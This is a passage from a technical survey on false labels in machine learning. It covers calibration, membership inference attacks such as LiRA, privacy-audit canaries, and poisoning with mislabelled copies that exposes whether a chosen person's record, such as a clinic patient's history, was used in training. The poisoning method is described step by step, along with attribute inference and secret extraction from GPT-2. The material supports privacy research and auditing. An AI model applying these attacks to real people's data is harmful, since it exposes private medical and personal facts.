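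Accuracy was a poor measure for this task even before the attack. Always answering "no stroke" would have been right for 95.2% of the clean test set, more than the forest achieved, and the forest missed about three quarters of the stroke cases. Chance may account for some of the reordering of inputs, because Imam reports no repeated training runs and two forests trained on the same clean data can rank the less important inputs differently.

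### How false labels change a model's confidence

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the number of predictions in the group.

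In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured both accuracy and calibration under false labels. They trained Laya, a language-based classifier that chooses between named options such as the department that should handle a customer's message, on 2,818 rows written and labelled by a language model. In most of the noisy runs, they replaced labels with other options at random. In one, they replaced each label selected for flipping with the wrong option that models trained without this noise most often confused with it. The table gives results on 1,065 test items whose labels they left unchanged.

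| False labels in training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 7.0% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 13.1% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 24.4% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | 8.9% | −7.2 points |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered average confidence from about 93% to 82%, turning an overconfident model into an underconfident one. Neither accuracy nor ECE shows this change, because accuracy doesn't depend on confidence and ECE measures the size of the gap between the two but not its direction. A company that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human reviewer could have many more answers to review, although the answers are as accurate as before.

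The fall in confidence is roughly what the false labels should cause. As with the mislabelled copy of the lottery scam, a model reduces its cross-entropy by lowering its confidence to match the share of correct labels. Multiplying the clean model's average confidence by 1 − η gives 84%, 75% and 56% for the three random flip rates, compared with measured values of 82%, 71% and 54%. Laya's training procedure also adjusts confidence on a held-back part of the training data, which contained the same share of false labels. Khan and Misri did not separate the two causes.

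At a 20% flip rate, flips to the most confusable option reduced accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random flips. These flips give all the false labels in a class the same wrong option, and that option is one the model already often confuses with the correct one. Khan and Misri did not test flips to a fixed but easily distinguished option, so their results can't show which property matters more. They also chose the confusable options by looking at errors on the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. Each noisy result comes from a single training run.

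False test labels can hide such changes because they distort the measured accuracy but not the model's confidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. If 10% of Laya's test labels had also been wrong at random, the model with 86.7% true accuracy would have scored about 79%. Its average confidence of 82% would have looked slightly too high when it was in fact too low. The paper corrects for this by estimating the average flip rate in each confidence group, which is easier than identifying individual false labels. The correction assumes uniform random flips, so it would not fit an attack on one class.

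Some systems express uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels instead of a probability. Conformal prediction uses held-out records to choose these sets and guarantees that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) warns that the guarantee fails if an attacker corrupts the training and held-out data, and proposes combining results from separate parts of both to limit the damage. Even when the guarantee holds, it is usually an average over all inputs. If trucks make up 2.7% of traffic, every truck could receive a set that omits "truck" without breaking a 90% guarantee.

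### What an evaluation should report

An evaluator should report the error for each class and the number of test records behind it. If a model classifies all 39 trucks in a test set correctly, its true error rate on trucks could still be 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trucks with no mistakes. If trucks are too rare in the data to supply that many, the evaluator can collect extra ones for the test and weight the classes by their real shares when calculating overall accuracy.

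Macro-F1 is a useful summary because it gives every class equal weight. It averages the F1 scores of the classes, each of which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with random flips on ten balanced classes, macro-F1 fell by almost the same amount as accuracy, so it added little information. With six vehicle classes, however, a fall in the F1 score for trucks from 0.6 to zero would lower macro-F1 by 10 points. With a hundred classes, the same fall would lower it by only 0.6 points, so macro-F1 cannot replace the individual scores.

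The confusion matrix also shows which wrong classes the model predicts. Mistaking trucks for buses lowers recall as much as mistaking them for cars, but only the latter helps an attacker who wants trucks to pass as cars. The evaluator should also report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy alongside the expected calibration error (ECE), ideally for each class, because an average over all classes can hide overconfidence on a rare one.

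All of these measurements need several clean training runs for comparison, and the evaluator should list each result because an average can hide a split like the one between Ajmal and colleagues' good and poor clean runs. Runs with the same accuracy can still disagree about individual cases. Khan and Misri's four clean models all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, yet pairs of them disagreed on an average of 9.5% of test items. The model trained with 10% random flips differed from a clean one on 8.1%, which is less than the average change from retraining on clean data alone.

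## What a model reveals about its training records

Equally accurate models can disagree in ways that reveal which records each one learned from, and membership inference relies on these differences. Giving a record a false label can make it much easier to detect, even when most other records in the dataset are nearly impossible to detect.

### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A trainer draws a dataset, trains a model on it and tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The attacker receives this record with its label and may query the model and collect more data of the same kind. The attacker must then say whether the record was a member, which a random guess gets right half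 the time.

The attacker already holds the record and learns only whether the model was trained on it, but that can be sensitive. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mental health clinic that trains a model on its patients' medical histories to predict how they will respond to treatment. An attacker who has a person's medical history and finds that the clinic trained on it learns that the person probably has a mental health condition.

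### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose two attackers each examine 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One makes many accusations and the other makes few.

| | Members accused | Non-members accused | Overall accuracy | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attack | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious attack | 100 | 1 | 55% | 99% |

The broad attack is more accurate overall, but none of its individual identifications is reliable. The cautious attack exposes 100 people almost with certainty. Researchers therefore report the share of members an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) while limiting the share of non-members it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate), usually to 0.1% or 1%. The cautious attack has a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 non-members, that limit allows only one false positive, so one unusual record could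 change the result. A reliable measurement needs many more non-members.

The simplest real attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on members. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a network trained on half of CIFAR-10. It was right 60% of the time, but only 48% of the records with the lowest 1% of losses were members. Many records are easy and have a low loss even if the network wasn't trained on them. The attack was reliable only at identifying non-members, since all of the records with the highest 1% of losses were non-members.

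### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attacker can account for some records being easier than others by finding out how models behave on this record when they have trained on it and when they have not. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), introduced by Carlini and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains many shadow models, which imitate the target. Half of them train on the record and half do not.
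2. The attacker asks each shadow model for the probability p of the record's label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). This is a rescaled form of the loss whose values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that had the record and another to the scores of those that did not.
4. The attacker computes the same score for the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

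If a photograph of a dog is falsely labelled "cat", models that never saw it might give "cat" a probability of 1%, and models that trained on it 90%. The average scores are −4.6 and 2.2. If the target model gives "cat" 80%, its score is 1.4. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1.5, that score is about 2,400 times as likely for a model that trained on the photograph. A typical, correctly labelled dog might get 99% without training and 99.5% with it. A target that gives it 99.5% produces a ratio of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence that the target trained on it.

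The mislabelled member has a loss of 0.22, while a typical dog photograph from outside the training set has a loss of 0.01. A single loss threshold between these values would classify the member as a non-member and the other photograph as a member.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the table below, "found" means the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The outlier attack, by Long and colleagues, makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

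| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 members found | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA used 256 shadow models here, each of which took about six minutes to train. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record being tested, then checks whether the target model's confidence on that record is surprisingly high compared with theirs. This version identified 7.1% of the CIFAR-10 records the target was trained on.

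Recent work suggests that such figures overstate the danger to the average record. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that LiRA was much weaker against models trained with standard techniques to limit overfitting, and weaker still when training also started from a pretrained model. The records it flagged at very low false-positive rates varied a lot between training runs, though its ranking of records by risk was more stable. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, showed that drawing all the shadow datasets from one fixed pool, a common practice, inflates the estimated leakage.

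Members are also usually rarer than in the game. If the 1,000 members in the earlier example were mixed with 99,000 non-members, the cautious attack would flag 100 members and 99 non-members, so only about half of the flagged records would be members. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records LiRA flagged were often substantially less likely to be members when members made up 10% or less of the records and the attacker had to set the threshold from shadow models alone.

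### How a wrong label exposes its own record

The one-nearest-neighbour program, which copies the label of the most similar training record, shows the effect most clearly. Suppose a healthy patient's record lies among others correctly labelled "healthy". If the patient's own label is also correct, the program returns "healthy" for that patient whether or not the record is present, because the next nearest record has the same label. If a clerk has entered "diabetic" by mistake, the program returns "diabetic" when the record is present and "healthy" when it is absent, so a single query reveals whether the patient's record was in the training data.

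A majority vote among five neighbours hides the mislabelled record again, because four correct labels outvote the false one. But if the program also reports the vote count, an attacker sees four to one when the record is in the training data and five to nil when it isn't. Most classifiers report probabilities, which give similar information.

This attack may be harder in practice than in the game, where the attacker is given the label used in training. An outsider who knows the patient's true diagnosis but not the clerk's mistake would run LiRA with the label "healthy" and look for high confidence in it, but training on the false label has lowered that confidence. The outsider could test every possible label, but each extra test adds another chance of wrongly concluding that the record was in the training set. A poisoner who picked the record and flipped its label already knows it is in the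 training set, so the leak mainly benefits other people.

Experiments confirm that mislabelled records are more exposed than typical ones. Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, gave them random labels and added them to the 50,000 training images. They measured each record's exposure as the distance between its two average scores, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. In the example above, this gives 2.3 for the mislabelled dog and 0.2 for the typical one. In the experiment, the measure was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and much higher for the mislabelled ones. Correctly labelled images from a slightly different source fell in between, so an unusual record is more exposed even if its label is right.

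In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how exposed individual records were by training 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack detected 4% of members overall but detected the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images included some that the dataset's makers had mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck". Others were ambiguous or atypical, such as a bird on a car or a boat on land.

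An unclear input can also expose a training record, even when its label is correct. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the most exposed images were mostly near the borders between classes and included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a wide sky. An attacker might therefore also expose a record by adding noise to its input, but these images were naturally unclear, so they do not show how much effect added noise would have.

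### Influence and memorisation

What gives a record away is its influence, meaning how much the model's behaviour changes when someone adds the record to the training set or removes it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used the same idea to define memorisation. A training algorithm memorises the label y of an input x if the model predicts y for x after training on the record but is unlikely to do so without it. The degree of memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

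P(model predicts y for x, with the record) − P(model predicts y for x, without the record).

For the one-nearest-neighbour program with correctly labelled neighbours, the difference is 0 for a typical record and 1 for a mislabelled one. *Why Train More?* (2023) derives a bound that links the success of membership inference to this difference.

Feldman explains that training algorithms memorise false labels as a side effect of memorising useful records. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare cases. If only one training photograph shows a boat on land, a model has to memorise it to recognise the next boat on land. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that mislabelled records are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training. An algorithm that learns the rare cases will therefore also learn many of the errors.

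*Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models* (Xu and Tan, 2025) measures a record's influence on its own prediction as the target model's score minus the average score of models trained without the record. This gives 6.0 for the mislabelled dog and 0.7 for the typical dog. In the paper's experiments, records with more influence got higher membership scores, and LiRA often missed members with little influence. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) likewise found that hard-to-learn records were the most exposed, and that their exposure began early in training.

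A model can fit a record very well without revealing whether that record was in its training set. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) give the example of an attacker who adds many identical copies of a record to the training set. The model then predicts the record's label with great confidence whether or not the original was included, so the original has almost no influence. Wrongly labelled copies can instead make it easier to tell whether someone else's record was in the training set.

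### Leakage under ordinary label noise

Most real datasets contain many false labels rather than a few planted ones, and there is little evidence on how such noise affects leakage. In the most detailed recent measurement, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the training labels in CIFAR-100. Of the 14 attacks they tried, 12 became more accurate. The table shows three of them. RMIA compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of other records, and modified entropy is a simpler score based on the model's confidence. "Found" again means the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

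| Attack | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 10% flipped | Members found, clean labels | Members found, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.15% | 78.85% | 2.50% | 3.26% |
| RMIA | 75.26% | 80.84% | 9.44% | 7.22% |
| Modified entropy | 81.97% | 87.49% | 8.92% | 9.18% |

Chen and colleagues did not report separate results for mislabelled and correctly labelled members, but the mislabelled ones cannot account for the whole rise in attack accuracy. They make up a tenth of the members, and so about a twentieth of a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. Even if an attack went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right, its accuracy would rise by only 5 points. RMIA and modified entropy improved by more than that, so the noise must also have made correctly labelled members easier to distinguish from non-members.

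The one-nearest-neighbour program shows how this can happen. With two well-separated classes and a flip rate η of 0.2, when a record is removed, the program uses the label of the nearest remaining record, which is false 20% of the time. Removing a correctly labelled record therefore changes the program's answer for that record with probability 0.2, whereas with clean labels it never would. False labels thus also expose the correctly labelled records near them. Removing a mislabelled record changes the answer with probability 0.8, compared with 1 if it were the only false label. The average over all records is 2η(1 − η), or 32%.

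The true-positive rates are harder to interpret. If LiRA had found every mislabelled member, it would have found at least 10% of all members. It found 3.26%, so it missed at least two thirds of the mislabelled ones. Two differences could explain the apparent conflict with the earlier experiments. Mislabelled records made up only about 2% of the training data in Carlini and colleagues' test, and Chen and colleagues used a weaker attack. Chen and colleagues trained five shadow models for the attacks that needed them, and Carlini and colleagues had found that LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64. Running a full-strength attack and reporting results separately for mislabelled and correctly labelled members would show whether a false label exposes a record as much when a tenth of all labels are wrong.

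In other tests, Chen and colleagues flipped between 1% and 50% of the labels and found that models trained on more false labels were generally more vulnerable. *Rethinking the impact of noisy labels in graph classification* (2024) had earlier reported the same trend for models that classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules. Both findings are about attack accuracy, which does not measure how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

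### Mislabelled records in privacy audits

Auditors exploit this weakness by planting mislabelled records, called canaries, and checking how often an attack detects them. Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 models to measure the risk to the most exposed real record, but their canary method needs only 64. They give 500 CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels and put each one into the training data of half the models, chosen at random. The LiRA attack then yields 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. The results came close to those for the most exposed real record. Auditing the 500 most exposed real images instead gave a true-positive rate of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

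Records with random wrong labels make good canaries because a model can't learn one from another. If an auditor instead planted 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn to recognise boats on land, and each picture would have less influence on it. A few hundred false labels among 50,000 records also do little harm to accuracy.

Canaries with false labels fail when part of the training does not use labels. In self-supervised learning, for example, a network first learns to represent images without labels, and a simple classifier then learns from the labelled data. The network may memorise an unusual image in the first stage, but a false label has no effect there. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend choosing canaries to fit each system.

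Auditors can also use mislabelled records to test whether a model reveals its training labels. In *BLIA* (2025), an attacker tries to infer the training labels of a two-class model, some of which are false. If the model had learned only the general pattern, the attacker would infer the true label, so recovering a false one is evidence that the model memorised it.

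## Mislabelled copies that expose a chosen record

In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can use mislabelled copies of someone else's record to find out whether that record was in the training data, whereas an auditor who plants a mislabelled canary learns only about that canary. For example, before a clinic trains its model, the attacker adds a few copies of a patient's record to the training data, all with the same wrong label. After training, the attacker queries the model to run a membership-inference attack on the original, correctly labelled record. The attacker adds data only once and has no other influence on training.

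### Why the copies need a wrong label

Correctly labelled copies would not help the attacker, because they leave the original with almost no influence on the model. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a CIFAR-10 record's scores in models trained with and without that record. The average scores were 1.34 standard deviations apart when the training data held no copies, but only 0.04 apart when it held exact copies with the correct label.

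Liu and colleagues measured an attack's success as its advantage over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect attack. For images that were already vulnerable, wrongly labelled copies raised the advantage from 0.55 to 0.79, while eight correctly labelled near-duplicates lowered it to 0.11.

### One record that breaks a tie

Tramèr and colleagues first worked out a perfect attack on nearest-neighbour classification. Suppose the clinic's program takes a majority vote among the five nearest records, and the patient's true label is "improved". The attacker adds four exact copies of the patient's record, two labelled "improved" and two labelled "not improved", plus a fifth record that differs very slightly from the patient's and is labelled "not improved". The attacker then asks the program to classify the patient.

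| Votes among the five nearest records | Patient's record present | Patient's record absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Improved" | 3 (the original and two copies) | 2 (two copies) |
| "Not improved" | 2 (two copies) | 3 (two copies and the near-copy) |
| Program's answer | "Improved" | "Not improved" |

If the original is present, it and the four exact copies fill all five places, so the near-copy is not counted. If the original is absent, the near-copy takes the fifth place and reverses the result of the vote. A single query therefore shows with certainty whether the original is present, provided that no other record is as close to the patient's as the near-copy.

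Without the added records, an attacker might be unable to tell whether the data included a patient surrounded by others labelled "improved", because the program would answer every query the same way with or without that patient's record.

The attack works only if the two labels are balanced closely enough among the added copies for the original record to decide the vote. If the attacker added four copies labelled "not improved" and none labelled "improved", the false label would win by at least four votes to one whether or not the original was present, and the attacker would learn nothing from the program's answer.

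### How the true record becomes an outlier

Neural networks don't count votes, and because training is random, one record is unlikely to decide an answer every time. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used mislabelled copies to turn an ordinary record into an outlier, since outliers are the easiest records to detect. A network that has learned from the copies that a picture of a ship is a "truck" will treat the original, labelled "ship", as an outlier.

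For one CIFAR-10 image, networks trained without poisoning gave the label "ship" a probability of 99.99% to 100% if they had trained on the image and 99.98% to 100% if they had not, so the ranges overlapped almost completely. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, the range was 0.4% to 28.5% for networks that had trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% for those that had not. Any probability above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training data.

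The change follows from cross-entropy, under which a record pulls up the score for its own label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. When p is 99.98%, the pull is 0.0002, so adding the original hardly changes the network. Once the copies have lowered p to 2.4%, the pull is 0.976, almost 5,000 times as strong. If the network matched the proportions of labels on the identical images, it would give "ship" a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%, with the original present and zero without it. Both values fall within the measured ranges.

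### From 7% to 59%

To measure the effect more broadly, Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 CIFAR-10 images at random and added between 1 and 16 copies of each, giving all copies of an image the same random wrong label. They trained 128 networks, each on the copies and a random half of the 50,000 original images. They then ran the LiRA attack on each network, using the other 127 as shadow models.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 7% of the CIFAR-10 training members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies of each target image. A single copy multiplied the detection rate by 1.75. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the detection rate from 22% to 69%. When the attack was set to find half of the CIFAR-10 members, poisoning cut the share of non-members wrongly identified as members from 24% to 0.05%.

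Poisoning makes the attack's individual membership guesses much more reliable when members are rare. Among 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, the attack without poisoning would flag 70 members and 99 non-members, so 41% of the flagged records would be members. With eight mislabelled copies of each record, it would flag 590 members and again 99 non-members, raising that share to 86%.

The very low error rates are less precise than they look. The experiment produced 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.05% corresponds to about eight mistakes. A few more or fewer mistakes would change the 480-fold improvement considerably, but not the conclusion that poisoning helps.

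For one target, eight mislabelled copies are about 0.03% of the 25,000 original images in a network's training set. To save computing time, Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 images at once. At eight copies per image, they added 2,000 copies, a total poisoning rate α of 7.4%. At 16 per image, they added 4,000, and α was 13.8%. With this many copies, test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, so the networks made about 50% more errors. An attacker interested in one person would add only a handful of records and would probably cause no measurable loss of accuracy.

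The attacks do not appear to have reinforced one another, since images outside the targeted group did not become easier to detect and a repeat with only 50 targets gave similar results. If they had reinforced one another, a single attack would be weaker than measured here.

The size of the improvement varies between experiments. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the attack on 250 CIFAR-10 images. At the same false-positive rate, the attack found 6.2% of members without poisoning, 18.0% with one mislabelled copy and 30.5% with eight. This confirms the direction of the effect, although the rate for eight copies was only about half that in the original experiment. The test was not fully independent, because three of the original researchers were on the team.

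### Records that used to be safe

Poisoning helps an attacker most with the records that are otherwise hardest to detect. Tramèr and colleagues identified the 5% of CIFAR-10 images on which the ordinary attack succeeded least often. They then trained new networks for the test, because some of these images might have escaped detection in the first networks by chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 0.1% of these images without poisoning, which is no better than guessing, and 43% with four mislabelled copies of each.

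Of the 5% of records that were easiest to detect, many already outliers, the ordinary attack found 73% of them, and poisoning made little difference. A patient can't rely on a typical medical history for protection if an attacker can add to the clinic's data. An audit that measures the risk to average records without poisoning would miss this danger.

### What the attacker needs to know and choose

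The choice of wrong label matters little, as long as all the copies have the same one. Tramèr and colleagues tried the wrong classes to which a trained network gave the highest and lowest probability, and both did slightly worse than a wrong class picked at random. Giving four copies four different labels did much worse, and at low false-positive rates the attack identified fewer members than it did without poisoning. Conflicting labels train the network to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, and including the original in the training set has little effect on that.

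Mislabelled copies worked better when the image was left unchanged. With eight copies per target, the team also tried adding random noise to the copies, rotating or shifting them, and changing them slightly so that a network would recognise the true class with more confidence, but all of these did worse.

The attacker does not need the exact record. In another test, the attacker had only the most similar other image in the dataset, often the same object from a different angle, and used it both to make the mislabelled copies and to query the network. With four copies, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

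This tolerance also makes a positive result harder to interpret. The network had never trained on a correctly labelled version of the queried image, so the result could only show that the training data held something similar. Liu and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale without poisoning. They tested a language model on news articles that were absent from its training data but had near-duplicates there. A LiRA test set to flag 1% of absent articles as members flagged 99.7% of these. A second poisoner could also mislead the first. *What Really is a Member? (2025)* describes poison that makes a membership test flag an absent record, and proves that tests that work better on clean data are more vulnerable to it.

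Shadow models adjust for some images being easier to classify than others, but training them takes data and a lot of computing power. An attacker who can poison the training data may not need them. With 16 mislabelled copies, the probabilities for different images fall into a similar range, so the attacker can use one threshold for all of them. This attack found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% of members without poisoning.

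### Filling in a missing detail

The same method can reveal the missing part of a record that the attacker partly knows. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, using networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knew everything in a person's record except their gender, and added copies with the wrong income label, half describing a man and half a woman. The network then had a high loss on both versions, but the true record lowered the loss on the version that matched it.

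With 16 copies per person, the attack identified 30% of the women, up from 1% without poisoning, while wrongly classifying 0.1% of the men as women. Other details in a record can also reveal a person's gender, so the attack was compared with a simple program that guessed gender from those details without using the income model. The attack did worse than this program without poisoning and beat it only with four or more copies.

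The results were weaker for marital status. Poisoning raised the share of unmarried people identified from 4% to 18% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At false-positive rates above 5%, the simple program did better even when the attacker used poisoning.

Language models have no separate labels, so the attacker has to supply a false continuation. In tests with small versions of GPT-2, the training text contained a secret, random six-digit number after a passage the attacker knew. The attacker added 64 copies of the passage, each followed by zeros, which cut the number of guesses needed to find the secret by a factor of about 3.5 on average. If the attacker could also choose the passage before the secret, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. Consistency mattered, as it does with labels, because following each copy with different random text made the secret harder to find than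 without poisoning.

### When more copies hide the record

All of these attacks use the model's probabilities, but many organisations give customers only the model's answer. A bank, for example, may say whether it has approved a loan but not how close the decision was. Chaudhari and colleagues tested mislabelled copies in this label-only setting by combining them with an existing attack that estimates how much an input has to change before the model's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, the existing attack alone found about 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is no better than guessing, and adding the copies reduced this to none.

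With 16 mislabelled copies of the ship picture, the network gave "ship" a probability of at most 28.5% even if it had trained on the original, so it would almost certainly answer with the wrong label whether or not it had. An attacker who sees only labels therefore gets the same answer in both cases, while one who sees probabilities can still distinguish 20% from 1%.

Chaudhari and colleagues derived the best possible label-only attack in a simplified model of training. Let C be the number of classes and k the number of mislabelled copies. Suppose training is q times as likely to produce a model that gets one more training record right. The probability that the model gives the target its true label is then

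record present: 1/(q^(k−1) + 1 + (C − 2)/q)

record absent: 1/(q^k + C − 1).

With ten classes and q = 100, these formulas give the following results.

| Mislabelled copies | True label given, record present | True label given, record absent | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 48.1% | 0.9% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Without mislabelled copies, the model gives 10% of non-members their true label by luck, so to limit false accusations, the attacker can accuse only a tenth of the records that get their true label of being members. With one copy, the model rarely gives non-members their true label but still gives it to members about half the time, because the original and the copy cancel out. Two copies outweigh the original, so the model hardly ever gives members their true label either.

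This simplified model assumes that the network learns nothing about the target from other records. But if the target is a typical ship, the network also learns the correct label from thousands of similar ships, and it may take several mislabelled copies to outweigh them. An unusual ship has fewer similar records, so one copy may be enough. The number of copies therefore needs to vary with the target.

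Extra copies can also defeat the attack if the developer removes duplicates before training. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that compares only the images and deletes every image in a group of duplicates. With one mislabelled copy, the attack found 89.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter deleted both images if the original was present, so the network classified the picture normally. Otherwise, the mislabelled copy stayed and lowered the probability of the true label. With more than one copy, the success rate fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing, because the filter deleted the copies as duplicates of each other whether or not the original was present.

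### Choosing the number of copies for each record

In Chameleon, an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues for the label-only setting, the attacker sets the number of mislabelled copies separately for each target. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the target and averages the probability they give its true label. If the average is above 15%, the attacker adds one mislabelled copy and trains the models again, repeating this until the average is 15% or below.

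At that point, a model that has not seen the record will usually misclassify it. The attacker does not need to train models that include the record, because the original slows the fall in probability. If the attacker stops early, a model trained on the original therefore has a good chance of still classifying it correctly. A lower threshold can lead the attacker to add too many copies, which weakens the attack.

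A single answer gives very little information, so the attacker also queries the finished model on 64 slightly altered versions of the target. The attacker selects versions that the shadow models treat much like the original. The share that the finished model classifies correctly is a rough substitute for the hidden probability.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested Chameleon on 500 targets from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of road sign photographs. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

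| | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier label-only attack, no poisoning | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Chameleon | 11.4% | 22.8% | 52.5% |
| Average copies added per target | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

On CIFAR-100, Chameleon used an average of 0.6 mislabelled copies per target. Many targets needed none, because models trained without them already gave the true label a low probability. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an attack using the best fixed number of copies identified only 8.1% of members, so most of Chameleon's success came from adapting the number to each record.

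Hiding the probabilities still protects many records. With eight copies per target and access to probabilities, the attack of Tramèr and colleagues found 91.4% of CIFAR-10 members at the same false-positive rate, four times as many as Chameleon found. Chameleon also needs shadow models to choose the number of copies. The full version trained 80 on CIFAR-10, but a version with 16 still found 15.8% of members. The number of shadow models does not grow with the number of targets, because each trains on a random half of the data and so leaves out about half of the targets.

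### A recent test on tables

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, tested mislabelled copies on the tabular foundation model TabPFN. The attacker tried to determine whether a particular row was in the model's context, and could add mislabelled copies of that row to the context. They measured the attack's overall success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table, "found" means the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

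| Dataset | AUC, no copies | AUC, 20 copies | Found, no copies | Found, 5 copies | Found, 10 copies | Found, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.66 | 1.00 | 4.7% | 61.4% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| Blood Transfusion | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 1.00 | 6.6% | 9.1% | 55.5% | 98.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 1.00 | 64.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| KC1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 10.0% | 12.7% | 39.2% | 67.0% |
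| Average | 0.73 | 0.96 | 17.3% | 36.6% | 56.0% | 75.4% |

Twenty copies raised the average AUC from 0.73 to 0.96 and the average share of members found from 17.3% to 75.4%. The unpoisoned figure of 17.3% is uncertain, because Wahdany and colleagues give 9.9% for apparently the same attack elsewhere in the paper, but the increase is large with either figure.

The Blood Transfusion results show why AUC alone can mislead. AUC rose with every increase in the number of copies, reaching 0.64 with five and 0.71 with ten, but the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 1.1% to 0.2% with five copies and to zero with ten. The attack generally ranked members above non-members more accurately, but the highest scores went almost entirely to non-members. With five or ten copies, an attacker who wanted a few near-certain identifications would have done better by guessing. The share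 of members found did not rise until there were 20 copies, when it reached 15.0%.

Wahdany and colleagues do not explain the drop, but near-duplicates might be responsible. If another donor in the context has the same values and true label as an absent target, that donor's row contradicts the mislabelled copies just as the target's own row would, so the attack wrongly flags the target as present. Checking whether the highest-scoring non-members had near-duplicates in the context would test this explanation.

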